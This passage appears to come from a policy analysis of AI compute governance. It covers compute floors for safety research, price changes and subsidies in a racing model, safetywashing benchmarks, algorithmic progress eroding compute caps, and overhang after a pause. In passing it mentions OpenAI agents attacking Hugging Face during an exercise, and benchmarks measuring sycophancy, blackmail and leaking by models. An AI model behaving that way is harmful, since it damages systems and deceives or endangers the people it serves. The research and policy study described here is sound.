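The first row matters most in practice because companies differ so much. Anthropic's stock-market filing implies that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. Because that is above 64 per cent, Gan concludes that such a company should slow its capability research to free up compute for safety. But the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so the research share could be below 64 per cent. Estimates for OpenAI put research and development at about three-quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about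 half in 2025, so Gan's conclusion would apply to it in the first year but not the second.

The exponent for customer value reflects how much value customers lose with each further chip they give up. At 0.25, that loss is large enough that the compute for safety should come from capability research instead. Gan chose 0.5 and doesn't claim to have measured it. He cites evidence on prices that suggests a much lower figure, which favours slowing research. The length of the period and the starting probability of catastrophe don't change where the compute should come from in any case he tested.

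A government willing to sacrifice much more customer value would also want to cut capability research. If it accepted a loss of up to 69 per cent of customer value, taking compute only from customers would lower the probability of catastrophe to 30 per cent. Taking it from capability research as well would lower the probability to 21 per cent, even if customers could use all the freed chips. The finding that nearly all the compute for safety can come from customers therefore holds only when the sacrifice is fairly small.

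Gan's results also support the AI Futures Project's worry about safety research that improves capabilities. He compared a regulator who has to fix the shares in advance with one who already knows how safety research works. If safety research doesn't advance capabilities, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.3 percentage points higher under the first regulator in Gan's main tests. If it does advance them, the gap can reach about 6 points at the 11.5 per cent budget. This is a good reason to begin with a 5 per cent floor and measure the effect on capabilities before raising it.

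Gan's model leaves out many of the difficulties of running a floor. He assumes that the regulator can see and enforce every share and that the company has no motive to cheat. He represents foreign rivals only by a 12-month limit on delay, and covers agreements between countries in a separate paper. Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool, and its 6 per cent estimate relies on rough labels for one week of work. Companies would need much better records of their compute use before an auditor could enforce even a 5 per cent floor.

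## Whether changing the price of compute makes AI development safer

A compute floor works only if someone can check how a company uses its chips. Changing the price of compute takes much less checking, and governments already do it, sometimes unintentionally. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how such changes affect safety when developers are racing to build a powerful AI system. It finds that either a higher or a lower price can make development safer, depending largely on how much harder it gets to make AI safe as it becomes more capable, which nobody has measured.

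### The model

Every developer buys compute at a price r per unit. It uses some of it, X_p, to improve performance and the rest, X_s, to improve safety:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, s is safety, and B and A are the developer's productivity at each, respectively. The exponents β and α set how strongly performance and safety respond to more compute. If an exponent is 0.5, quadrupling the compute doubles the result. θ (theta) sets how much performance reduces safety. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer also puts more compute into safety. θ could be negative in a market where unsafe products don't sell, such as self-driving cars.

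In the model, a developer's safety, s, is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. If s is 9, the odds are 9 to 1, and its chance of avoiding one is s ÷ (1 + s), or 90 per cent.

A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of everyone's performance:

q_i = p_i ÷ (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)

A developer with twice the performance of its only rival therefore wins two times out of three. Its expected payoff, u, is:

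u_i = σ_i × q_i − (1 − σ) × d_i − r × (X_s + X_p)

The prize for winning is worth 1, and σ_i is the chance that no disaster occurs if developer i wins. The overall chance of avoiding a disaster, whoever wins, is σ. Developer i loses d_i if a disaster occurs, and the last term is its spending on compute. Developers in this model value safety only because they would lose the prize and d_i in a disaster.

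Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. In their main version, any developer can cause a disaster, so σ, the chance that no disaster occurs, is the product of the developers' individual chances of avoiding one. If two developers each have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, σ is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. In the alternative, only the winner can cause a disaster, so σ for the same two developers is 90 per cent.

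A computer program then searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own spending. The equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so Jensen and colleagues checked their claims at many combinations of values instead of proving them.

### When dearer compute makes developers safer

Putting the first equation into the second gives safety in terms of compute alone:

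s = (A ÷ B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When θβ is larger than α, the exponent is negative, so more compute makes the developer less safe. A higher price leads developers to buy less compute, so for identical developers it raises safety only if θ > α/β.

The table shows what happens when α and β are both 0.5 and a developer that starts with odds of 9 to 1 doubles all its compute.

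| θ | Safety odds multiplied by | New chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2^0.25 ≈ 1.19 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 2^(−0.25) ≈ 0.84 | 88.3% |

The paper's introduction gets the condition backwards. It states that more expensive compute makes AI development safer when safety responds more strongly to spending on safety than to spending on performance. This section gives the paper's formal claim instead, because the derivation supports it.

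This calculation keeps the split of compute between safety and performance fixed. When Jensen and colleagues let developers change the split, the dividing line stays the same, but the effects on safety should be smaller. A developer that has become safer gains less from further safety work, so it moves some compute back to performance.

The formula also suggests that ordinary price changes have little effect on safety. Suppose θ is 1.5 and a tax raises the price of compute by 10 per cent. A developer with a fixed budget buys about 9 per cent less, and its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 2.4 per cent, which takes the probability from 90 to 90.2 per cent. The price would have to rise about twentyfold for the probability to reach 95 per cent, and by more once developers adjusted their split. A rise that large would be more like a cap than a tax. These exponents are only illustrative, but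 even if the odds rose in proportion to the price, the 10 per cent tax would raise the probability only to 90.8 per cent.

### Subsidising one developer

A funder could instead make compute cheaper for a single developer. In the model, if the subsidy is large enough and a disaster is worse than just losing the prize, the funder can make a disaster as unlikely as it wants. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer gains almost nothing from extra performance and uses its cheap compute for safety.

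A subsidy can reduce safety if it is too small. As one developer's price falls in the simulations, safety eventually rises towards certainty, but it declines first unless θ is fairly low. Even halving the price isn't always enough. In a simulation where one developer was twice as productive as the other and θ was high, giving either or both of them compute at half price was more dangerous than giving no subsidy.

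The result for very large subsidies also depends on the prize being fixed. A real company usually earns more from a better model even when no rival is close, so it would probably use much of its subsidised compute to improve performance.

Choosing whom to subsidise is hard because the effect on safety depends on θ. When θ is high, developers are reluctant to spend on safety because they fear falling behind. Subsidising the more productive one widens its lead and eases some of that pressure. When θ is low, both would have invested in safety anyway, and a wider gap pushes the weaker one to skimp on safety.

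In Jensen and colleagues' model, a funder often should not favour the more careful developer. They first define a careful developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve, meaning it thinks A is low. If its rival thinks safety is very easy to achieve, subsidising the careful developer is better, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only slightly, subsidising the careful developer can do more harm than subsidising the rival.

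The paper also models the careful developer as the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. In one simulation, one developer expected to lose twice as much as the other, and subsidising the less worried developer was safer at every value of θ shown. The less worried developer cuts corners when it falls behind, while the careful one mostly does not, so it can be safer to let the careful one trail. None of this applies to an organisation that cares only about safety, but a modest subsidy could backfire if it goes to a company that has a good safety record and also wants to lead the market.

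Several of these results depend on how the developers' risks combine:

| Policy | If any developer can cause a disaster | If only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer compute for identical developers | Safer only if θ > α/β | Same |
| Very large subsidy to one developer | Disaster becomes very unlikely | Same |
| Subsidising the more productive developer instead of its rival | Worse at low θ, better at high θ | Better only if θ > −1 |
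| Subsidising the developer that thinks safety is much harder, instead of its rival | Not reliably better | Better |
| Subsidising the developer that expects a disaster to cost more, instead of its rival | Worse at low θ, unclear at higher θ | Mostly the same, with exceptions near θ = 0 |

The version in which any developer can cause a disaster seems closer to reality. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an exercise, and the company didn't have to beat its competitors first for that to happen. This weakens the case for targeted subsidies, because the model's best argument for helping the careful developer holds only in the other version.

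### How much the assumptions matter

The model assumes full information, so developers and the funder know every developer's abilities and beliefs. In practice, if a funder offered cheap compute to careful companies, every company would claim to be careful.

The model also assumes that no developer can enter or leave the race, which probably makes subsidies look better than they are. Cheaper compute would attract new developers, and if any of them can cause a disaster, each one adds risk. If three developers each have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, the chance that all of them avoid one is 73 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for two developers. Cheaper compute could therefore reduce overall safety even if it made each developer safer. More expensive compute could have the opposite effect by driving out the weakest developers.

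Compute is also the only input in the model, although developers need data and skilled people as well. When chips become more expensive, a company can hire researchers to find more efficient methods. The effect on safety depends on whether safety or performance work relies more on chips. If safety research depends more on people, cheap compute helps performance more than safety, so α is small relative to β and more expensive compute is more likely to be the safer choice. AI agents that carry out safety experiments could change this by letting safety teams use compute for work that people would otherwise do.

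Finally, developers in the model choose only once, at a single moment, so it leaves out one of the main arguments for restricting compute, which is that slower progress gives safety researchers more time.

### What data would settle the question

The condition θ > α/β is the same as θβ > α, which is easier to test. Researchers don't need to estimate θ separately. They need to know how fast safety falls when a developer puts more compute into performance, and how fast it rises when the developer puts more into safety:

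ln s = constant + α × ln X_s − θβ × ln X_p

A laboratory could train models of several sizes, give each the same amount of safety training, and count how often each fails. It could then keep size fixed and vary the safety training. Suppose ten times the performance compute cut the odds of safe behaviour from 20:1 to 10:1, while ten times the safety training raised them from 10:1 to 40:1. Then θβ would be about 0.3 and α about 0.6, so cheaper compute would make developers safer.

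Company records would be a poor substitute for this experiment. Companies that spend more on performance often also spend more on safety and use newer methods, so the effects would be hard to separate. The results for developers with different productivity also depend on θ itself. Estimating θ would require a measure of how performance affects a company's chance of winning, perhaps based on market share.

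Jensen and colleagues had good evidence that performance follows this kind of curve as compute grows, but much less evidence that safety does. Researchers cannot count disasters that have not happened, so an experiment would have to count ordinary failures instead. Its results would be only as reliable as the safety benchmarks used to measure those failures.

### Whether safety research is separate from capability research

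Many of those benchmarks partly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of general ability into one capability score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability score and, where estimates were available, by training compute.

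A correlation of 1 in the table means more capable models are always safer on that benchmark, and −1 means they are always less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
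| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with the capability score or with one another, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.4 low. Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company can improve its scores on these just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

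The table also bears on θ, because some measures of safety improve with compute and others worsen. Larger models know more about ethics, but they also flatter users more and know more about weapons. Since knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe increases with compute, the table gives some support for a high θ where it matters most. This support is weak, because a model that knows how to make a weapon may still refuse to help, and the correlations show the direction of the relationship but not its size.

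Critics have replied in online discussions that a benchmark's correlation with capability is weak evidence about the research that uses it. A researcher can apply a new method to one model and compare its scores before and after, so general ability is unlikely to distort the result. The Anthropic experiment with automated safety researchers worked this way. Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons help, but say researchers have often abandoned them once a benchmark became popular. Another reply is that companies invest so much more in capability research that anything safety research adds to capability hardly matters. This argument is reasonable for a small grant programme, but less so for a rule that moved a quarter of the industry's compute into safety.

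Later studies support the warning but complicate it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks of the same kind, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The accuracy score on BBQ, a popular bias test, followed reasoning ability more closely than other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, recent commercial releases often report no other measure of bias. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or refuse harmless ones, were exceptions that did measure something distinct. The main findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

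Benchmarks for AI agents show a weaker link between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and scores on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the same ranking as a measure of alignment, which illustrates how easily the labels "capability" and "alignment" get mixed up.

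Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that models with more academic knowledge were better at completing tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when they added more models. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety depending on who had built them, so developers' choices may matter as well as scale.

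That study also gives a reason not to pay for benchmark scores. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe behaviour to some degree.

### What this means for subsidies limited to safety

A subsidy for safety work can still help even if the work also makes AI more capable. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, with α at 0.5, doubling safety compute raises the safety odds by 41 per cent. If θ is 1.5, the research would have to raise performance by 26 per cent to cancel that gain. If θ is 0.5, it would have to double performance. A funder therefore only needs to reject projects that would make AI much more capable.

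The stronger reason not to subsidise work on safety problems that disappear as models improve is that companies would probably do it anyway. Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that persist or get worse with scale, and reporting each new benchmark's correlation with capability. They also say grant applications are one cause of safetywashing, because researchers describe ordinary capability work as safety work to please funders. A larger subsidy would increase that temptation. Funders could reduce it by asking applicants to test their methods on a fixed model and report changes in both safety and general ability.

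Giving AI companies compute for safety research also may not increase the total amount they use for it. If a company already uses 5 units and a funder gives it 3 more, the company can cut its own contribution to 2 and keep the savings. Paying part of the cost of each additional unit would avoid this, as would requiring companies to use a minimum amount of compute for safety. A funder could also give the compute to outside researchers who had no chips.

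### Taxing chips to pay for safety research

Charles Jones (2025) ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by asking whether governments should tax GPUs and use the revenue for safety research, but he doesn't model the tax. His business school, Stanford GSB (2026), reports that he sees the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company races because it expects the others to race whatever it does, even though all of them might be better off if everyone slowed down. A tax would at least apply to all the companies within a government's reach.

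Jones's paper is about how much to spend. A simple version of his calculation multiplies three numbers: how strongly spending reduces the risk, the size of the risk, and the value of a life compared with a year's consumption. If 1 per cent more spending cuts the risk by 0.01 per cent of its size, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, then:

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

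This would justify spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP a year. In 10 million runs of the full model with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. The best level was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones has no measurement of how well the spending works and assumes a range instead, so his results are a stronger case for looking for effective safety research than for any particular budget.

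A 10 per cent tax on Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales would raise about $43 billion a year if sales stayed at the rate of its latest quarter. That is about 0.14 per cent of American GDP, but more than a thousand times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. Safety research is already short of experienced people, so it could not absorb that much money quickly. If the government spent the money on compute for safety researchers, it would restore much of the demand for chips that the tax had removed.

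Judging by Jensen and colleagues' model, most of the benefit would have to come from the spending. A 10 per cent price rise does little for safety by itself, and slightly reduces it if θ is low. A flat tax would also make safety research more expensive in companies and universities. Refunding the tax on compute used for safety research would fix that and encourage developers to shift chips towards safety. But a refund, like a compute floor, would give companies a reason to relabel capability work as safety research.

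## How long a compute cap holds and what happens when it ends

A compute cap set in FLOP gets weaker over time, because developers keep finding ways to build the same AI with fewer operations. By contrast, a tax that adds 10 per cent to the price of chips this year will still add about 10 per cent in five years. A cap may also end, and some people fear that AI would then advance faster than if governments had never restricted it. A measure that helps with one of these problems can make the other worse.

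### How fast better methods weaken a cap

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same ability with less training compute, though most measurements of it also include gains from better training data. Researchers usually express it as a factor per year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60, so after a year developers would need between a third and a sixtieth of the compute they needed before.

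If the factor is g, the time for an ability's compute requirement to fall from C₀ to C₁ is:

years = log(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ log(g)

Suppose an ability needs 10^24 FLOP today, the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. To need only 10^22 FLOP, the requirement has to fall a hundredfold:

log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

log(100) ÷ log(60) ≈ 1.1 years

At the slower working rate used earlier, the 16 H100s that the treaty would let anyone keep undeclared could complete 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. So between one and four years after the treaty began, a small group could use uninspected hardware to train a model that the treaty had originally put out of reach. If the compute needed fell another tenfold, to 10^21 FLOP, a single H100 could train the model in a month. That would happen 6.3 years after the treaty began at the low rate of decline, or 1.7 years after at the high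 rate.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which looked at models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, so it misses the large gains from post-training since then. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the factor between about 3 and 4. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of them measured the price of running models instead of the compute used to train them, and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

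Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure of ability. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then looked at families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, to see how much capability rises with compute alone. They call this slope k. Any further improvement over time, Δb, they attributed to better methods and data:

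factor per year = exp(Δb ÷ k) = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, because its estimate rests on only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two families give factors of 5 and 4, but the third gives 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the draft treaty. For each of a dozen or so score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the author found the first model to reach that level, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fitted a line through them. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. An average weighted towards levels with more data was 57-fold, which the author rounded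 to 60.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all of these and gives a best guess of a factor of 10 for all kinds of training compute, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50.

| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | Pre-training compute, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given capability score, mostly pre-training and without distilled models | 6 | 2.6 years |
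| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training compute | 10 | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | Least compute yet used to reach a given benchmark score, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | Same | 60 | 1.1 years |

The estimates also measure two different rates. MIRI's figures describe catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls once somebody has reached it. This determines how long a cap keeps existing abilities away from small groups. The other rate is how fast the best models would improve if nobody had more compute than today, which determines whether developers who obey the cap will reach new abilities anyway. A government that adopts a cap to prevent superintelligence, which nobody has built, should care more about this second rate, which is probably lower and harder to measure.

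### Why 60 is a poor guide to the long run

Catch-up is fast partly because developers can distil larger models into smaller ones. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities for 3 per cent of the compute. If a cap stops developers from training larger models, they can still distil the existing ones, but they will run out of better models to distil.

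Some methods help more at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If most improvements work like this, they help less with a small model trained in secret, and developers under a cap lose part of the benefit of each new idea. But the experiments used tiny models, and the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to reach its conclusions about modern ones. Epoch AI notes that AI recently improved during a year when training compute barely grew, probably because of better data, so a cap would not stop progress by itself.

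The figure of 60 also rests on little data. Each score level had at most eight record-setting models, and some had only two. The slopes ranged from about 2 times a year to about 30,000 times a year, and the highest came from models released within seven months of one another. Critics in the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell to 44, but the median stayed at 16. Another objection is that newer models score higher partly because their developers train them for these benchmarks. Many also reason at length before answering, which saves training compute but uses more compute at inference.

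Rates this high occur over short periods. One of Alibaba's Qwen models outperformed a predecessor from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold fall in a year. But if the compute requirement fell 60-fold every year for four years, the total fall would be 13 million-fold. An ability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would then need less than 10^17, which a single H100 could complete in about three minutes. The researcher who made the estimate doesn't expect the full rate to continue even for a year. He forecasts a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200, and one of his main critics forecast a fall of about 13-fold for a particular level of ability.

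Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year seems the most reasonable for planning. At that rate, a fixed compute cap becomes about 100 times less restrictive in two years. The estimate's 80 per cent interval puts that time anywhere from 14 months to more than six years, so a government could not know in advance how long its cap would last.

### Lowering the limit or restricting research

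A government could lower the limit as training methods improve. If training became 10 times more efficient each year, the threshold for a ban would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^23 after one year and 10^22 after two. The limit on undeclared clusters would also have to fall, from 16 chips to one or two in the first year. After that, inspectors would have to look for single chips and, eventually, the graphics cards in people's homes. Barnett thinks compute-based controls would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

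Distributed training, in which many small clusters work on one model over the internet, could shorten the time a compute cap holds. Governments could limit the memory of undeclared clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but Barnett expects that skilled developers could hide from the providers.

Barnett sorts such threats by whether governments could undo them. They could repair weak monitoring equipment or persuade a reluctant state to accept inspections, but they would struggle to collect chips that had spread around the world. Algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method. A dangerous model is also almost impossible to undo, because its developer cannot prove that every copy is gone, and a few chips can run it even though training it may take 10,000 or more. He therefore wants governments to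 track chips and develop monitoring methods now, before they know whether they will need a cap.

Instead of lowering the limit, governments could restrict the research that makes it obsolete. Barnett thinks they would need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. The Scher draft treaty already includes them, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how countries could check that others were complying.

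The case for restricting research too is that a rule on compute alone leaves algorithms and data free to advance. Enforcement may also be easier than it sounds. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, although the count ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one includes. A government would struggle to recruit many of the best secretly. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need a lot of chips to be sure a method works, and inspectors can find those chips.

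Most researchers would also obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, which could make a cap last considerably longer. Suppose algorithmic progress normally cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, and effort falls to a tenth. If the rate of progress (measured on a logarithmic scale) falls in proportion to effort, a hundredfold fall in required compute takes 20 years instead of two. If the rate falls only with the square root of effort, because researchers pursue the most promising ideas first, it takes about six. Both estimates depend on Scher's guess, which he calls speculative.

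One argument against restrictions is that they would be hard to enforce. Scher reports that researchers developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight is half the number that the draft treaty would let anyone own undeclared, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Researchers could also move to countries outside the agreement, and states may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. If AI systems take over most research, the small number of human experts would no longer help enforcement, because anyone with the right model could make copies of that model.

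The loss of freedom is the more serious objection. Scher lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance. Some are ordinary, such as protecting whistleblowers or placing auditors in AI companies. Others include monitoring software on researchers' computers, review of papers before publication, sting operations and polygraph tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. He doesn't endorse all of them, and he doesn't decide which research should be illegal. That may be the hardest question, because safety and capability research overlap so much. A ban on improving efficiency could also hold back cheaper tools for hospitals and schools.

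Restrictions could still work despite these objections, but a long-lasting cap requires much more than limiting data centres. A government unwilling to police research should expect a fixed compute cap to gain it a few years at most.

### Whether progress jumps when a cap ends

Even if a cap works, developers may accumulate chips and ideas they aren't allowed to combine, so that they could quickly build much stronger models once the cap ended. The gap between the models they could quickly build and the ones they have built is called an overhang.

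AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap leads to a later jump in progress only if two conditions hold. The cap must end suddenly or developers must find a way round it, and they must then be able to catch up to roughly where they would have been without it. If the cap ends but they can't catch up, progress resumes at its old pace and the cap has only delayed it.

A cap could end suddenly if the law expires, developers meet a condition for lifting it, a new government repeals it, a court strikes it down, or news of a rival's breakthrough causes a panic. AI Impacts considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. Recent American experience suggests the danger is real. The 2023 executive order did not outlast a change of president, and Texas lifted its permit halt early. Neither measure was a cap, but both show how quickly a rule can disappear when it depends on one official's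 decision. The Sanders bill handles this better in theory, because a licensing system would replace its temporary limit.

It is harder to judge how much developers can catch up after a cap ends. AI Impacts describes two extremes. In one, developers immediately reach the level they would have reached without the cap, so a two-year pause is followed by two years of progress at once. In the other, they resume from where they stopped, and every later model arrives two years late. AI Impacts thinks the actual outcome would fall between these extremes but doesn't know where.

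Companies would probably catch up quickly after a cap on training runs ends, mainly because they can keep buying chips to serve customers during the cap and then move them to training. Researchers can also keep improving methods on small models, unless the law forbids it. Catching up would be slower after a cap on clusters, because companies would first have to bring their chips together and connect them.

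Several things would slow developers down whatever the type of cap. They learn from each training run how to do the next, so a run of 10^28 FLOP goes better for a team that did one of 10^27 a year earlier. The engineering problems of a much larger run only appear when someone tries it. Companies would also have less to invest, because new models bring in revenue, investors and talented staff. Data centres that nobody started during the cap would take time to build afterwards. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger projects take longer to complete and investors prefer to expand in steps, checking the returns before spending more.

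The supply of chips during the cap therefore has a large effect on what happens afterwards. Suppose AI research stops completely for 24 months while the world's compute keeps doubling every six months. The stock of compute grows by a factor of:

2^(24 ÷ 6) = 16

If the pace of research is proportional to the square root of compute, as in Gan's model of a compute floor, research with 16 times as much compute restarts at √16 = 4 times its old pace. If compute had doubled only once a year, research would restart at twice its old pace, and if nobody had added any chips, at its old pace.

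This affects how much time the pause gains. Without a pause, the pace would also have risen as compute grew. The table compares the two cases, assuming compute keeps doubling every six months throughout.

| Time to reach a given level without a pause | Time to reach it after the pause ends | Overall delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| 24 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 36 months | 17 months | 5 to 6 months |
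| 48 months | 27 months | 3 months |

The pause delays every level of ability, but it delays more distant levels less. If the dangerous systems were four years off when the pause began, they would arrive only three months later than without it, and the world would pass through the earlier stages much faster. If nobody had added chips during the pause, and growth had then resumed at its usual rate, every level would arrive the full 24 months late.

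These figures exaggerate the jump because they assume that companies buy chips as eagerly as before and use them all well from the first day, and they leave out the loss of experience and investment described above. But they also leave out any improvement in methods during the pause, which would make the jump larger.

A jump in AI progress when a cap ends would rush the later stages of development, when extra time is probably most useful to safety researchers. AI Impacts adds that steady progress gives governments and the public time to adapt. An early pause that ends suddenly could use up the public's patience when extra time helps least.

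### Plan A and stored compute

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a plan called Plan A, in which action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios, it has companies in several countries develop AI slowly under a "verified slowdown".

Plan A is almost the reverse of a compute cap. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a sympathetic critique, explains that the plan pauses software improvements from about 2030 but lets compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. One reason is that extra compute lets developers use safer but less efficient designs, such as large models that reason in text people can read. Another is that secret projects can copy new methods more easily than they can obtain chips.

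The plan describes the accumulated chips as dry tinder, because a race would move much faster if the agreement broke down. Forethought cites the same team's estimate that, once AI systems are doing AI research, ten times the compute makes it about five times as fast. Under a square-root relationship, it would be about three times as fast. The table shows how long a year's worth of such research would take under each assumption.

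| When the agreement breaks down | Growth in compute | At the plan's estimate | With a square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days |

The shortest times are hard to believe. A commenter on the forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If a researcher has to wait a week for an experiment's result, more chips won't shorten the wait. But even if a year of progress took two months, governments would have very little time to react.

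One of the plan's authors has published personal estimates of the chance of a great future under three policies:

- 95 per cent with a ten-year slowdown that governments run well, along the lines of Plan A
- 50 per cent with a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh, uniform compute caps and makes no exception for safety research
- 20 per cent with no slowdown

The author thinks uniform caps do so much worse partly because regulators couldn't tell safety research from capability research, so a cap would hold back both. Safety work on weak models might also be of little use for later, very different ones. The author warns that a badly timed or managed slowdown could even leave the world worse off than no slowdown, by wasting political support and letting chips pile up.

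These numbers are one person's judgement, and nobody can test them. The 95 per cent also seems to assume that the agreement survives, although a co-author puts the chance that it breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years at about half. If a breakdown reduced the chance of a great future to the 20 per cent of no slowdown, the overall chance under Plan A would be:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5%

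That is not much better than the estimate for uniform caps, although a treaty based on caps could also break down. The estimates show more clearly that someone who thinks uniform caps are a poor policy, and takes the problem of stored compute seriously, still considers them much better than nothing.

### Ending a cap safely

AI Impacts suggests that governments should decide what will follow a compute cap before they adopt it. They could raise the cap gradually, or replace it with safety audits of large training runs, so that the restrictions would not all end at once.

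Raising the ceiling gradually is hard if chips keep accumulating. In the earlier example, compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, and by the end of the pause developers can do runs 16 times larger than the ceiling allows. If the government then lets the ceiling quadruple each year, the gap stays the same. To close it in two years, the ceiling would have to rise 16-fold each year, compared with the normal fourfold growth in compute. A government can avoid a rush only by keeping the ceiling in force for much longer or by also slowing the supply of chips.

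Under Plan A, each side could destroy the other's compute if the agreement failed. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them encrypted permission to continue. Forethought doubts that either country could detect cheating and respond within days, and even that might be too late. It also doubts that either would choose to respond, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, and it would have to destroy chip factories too, or the rival could rebuild.

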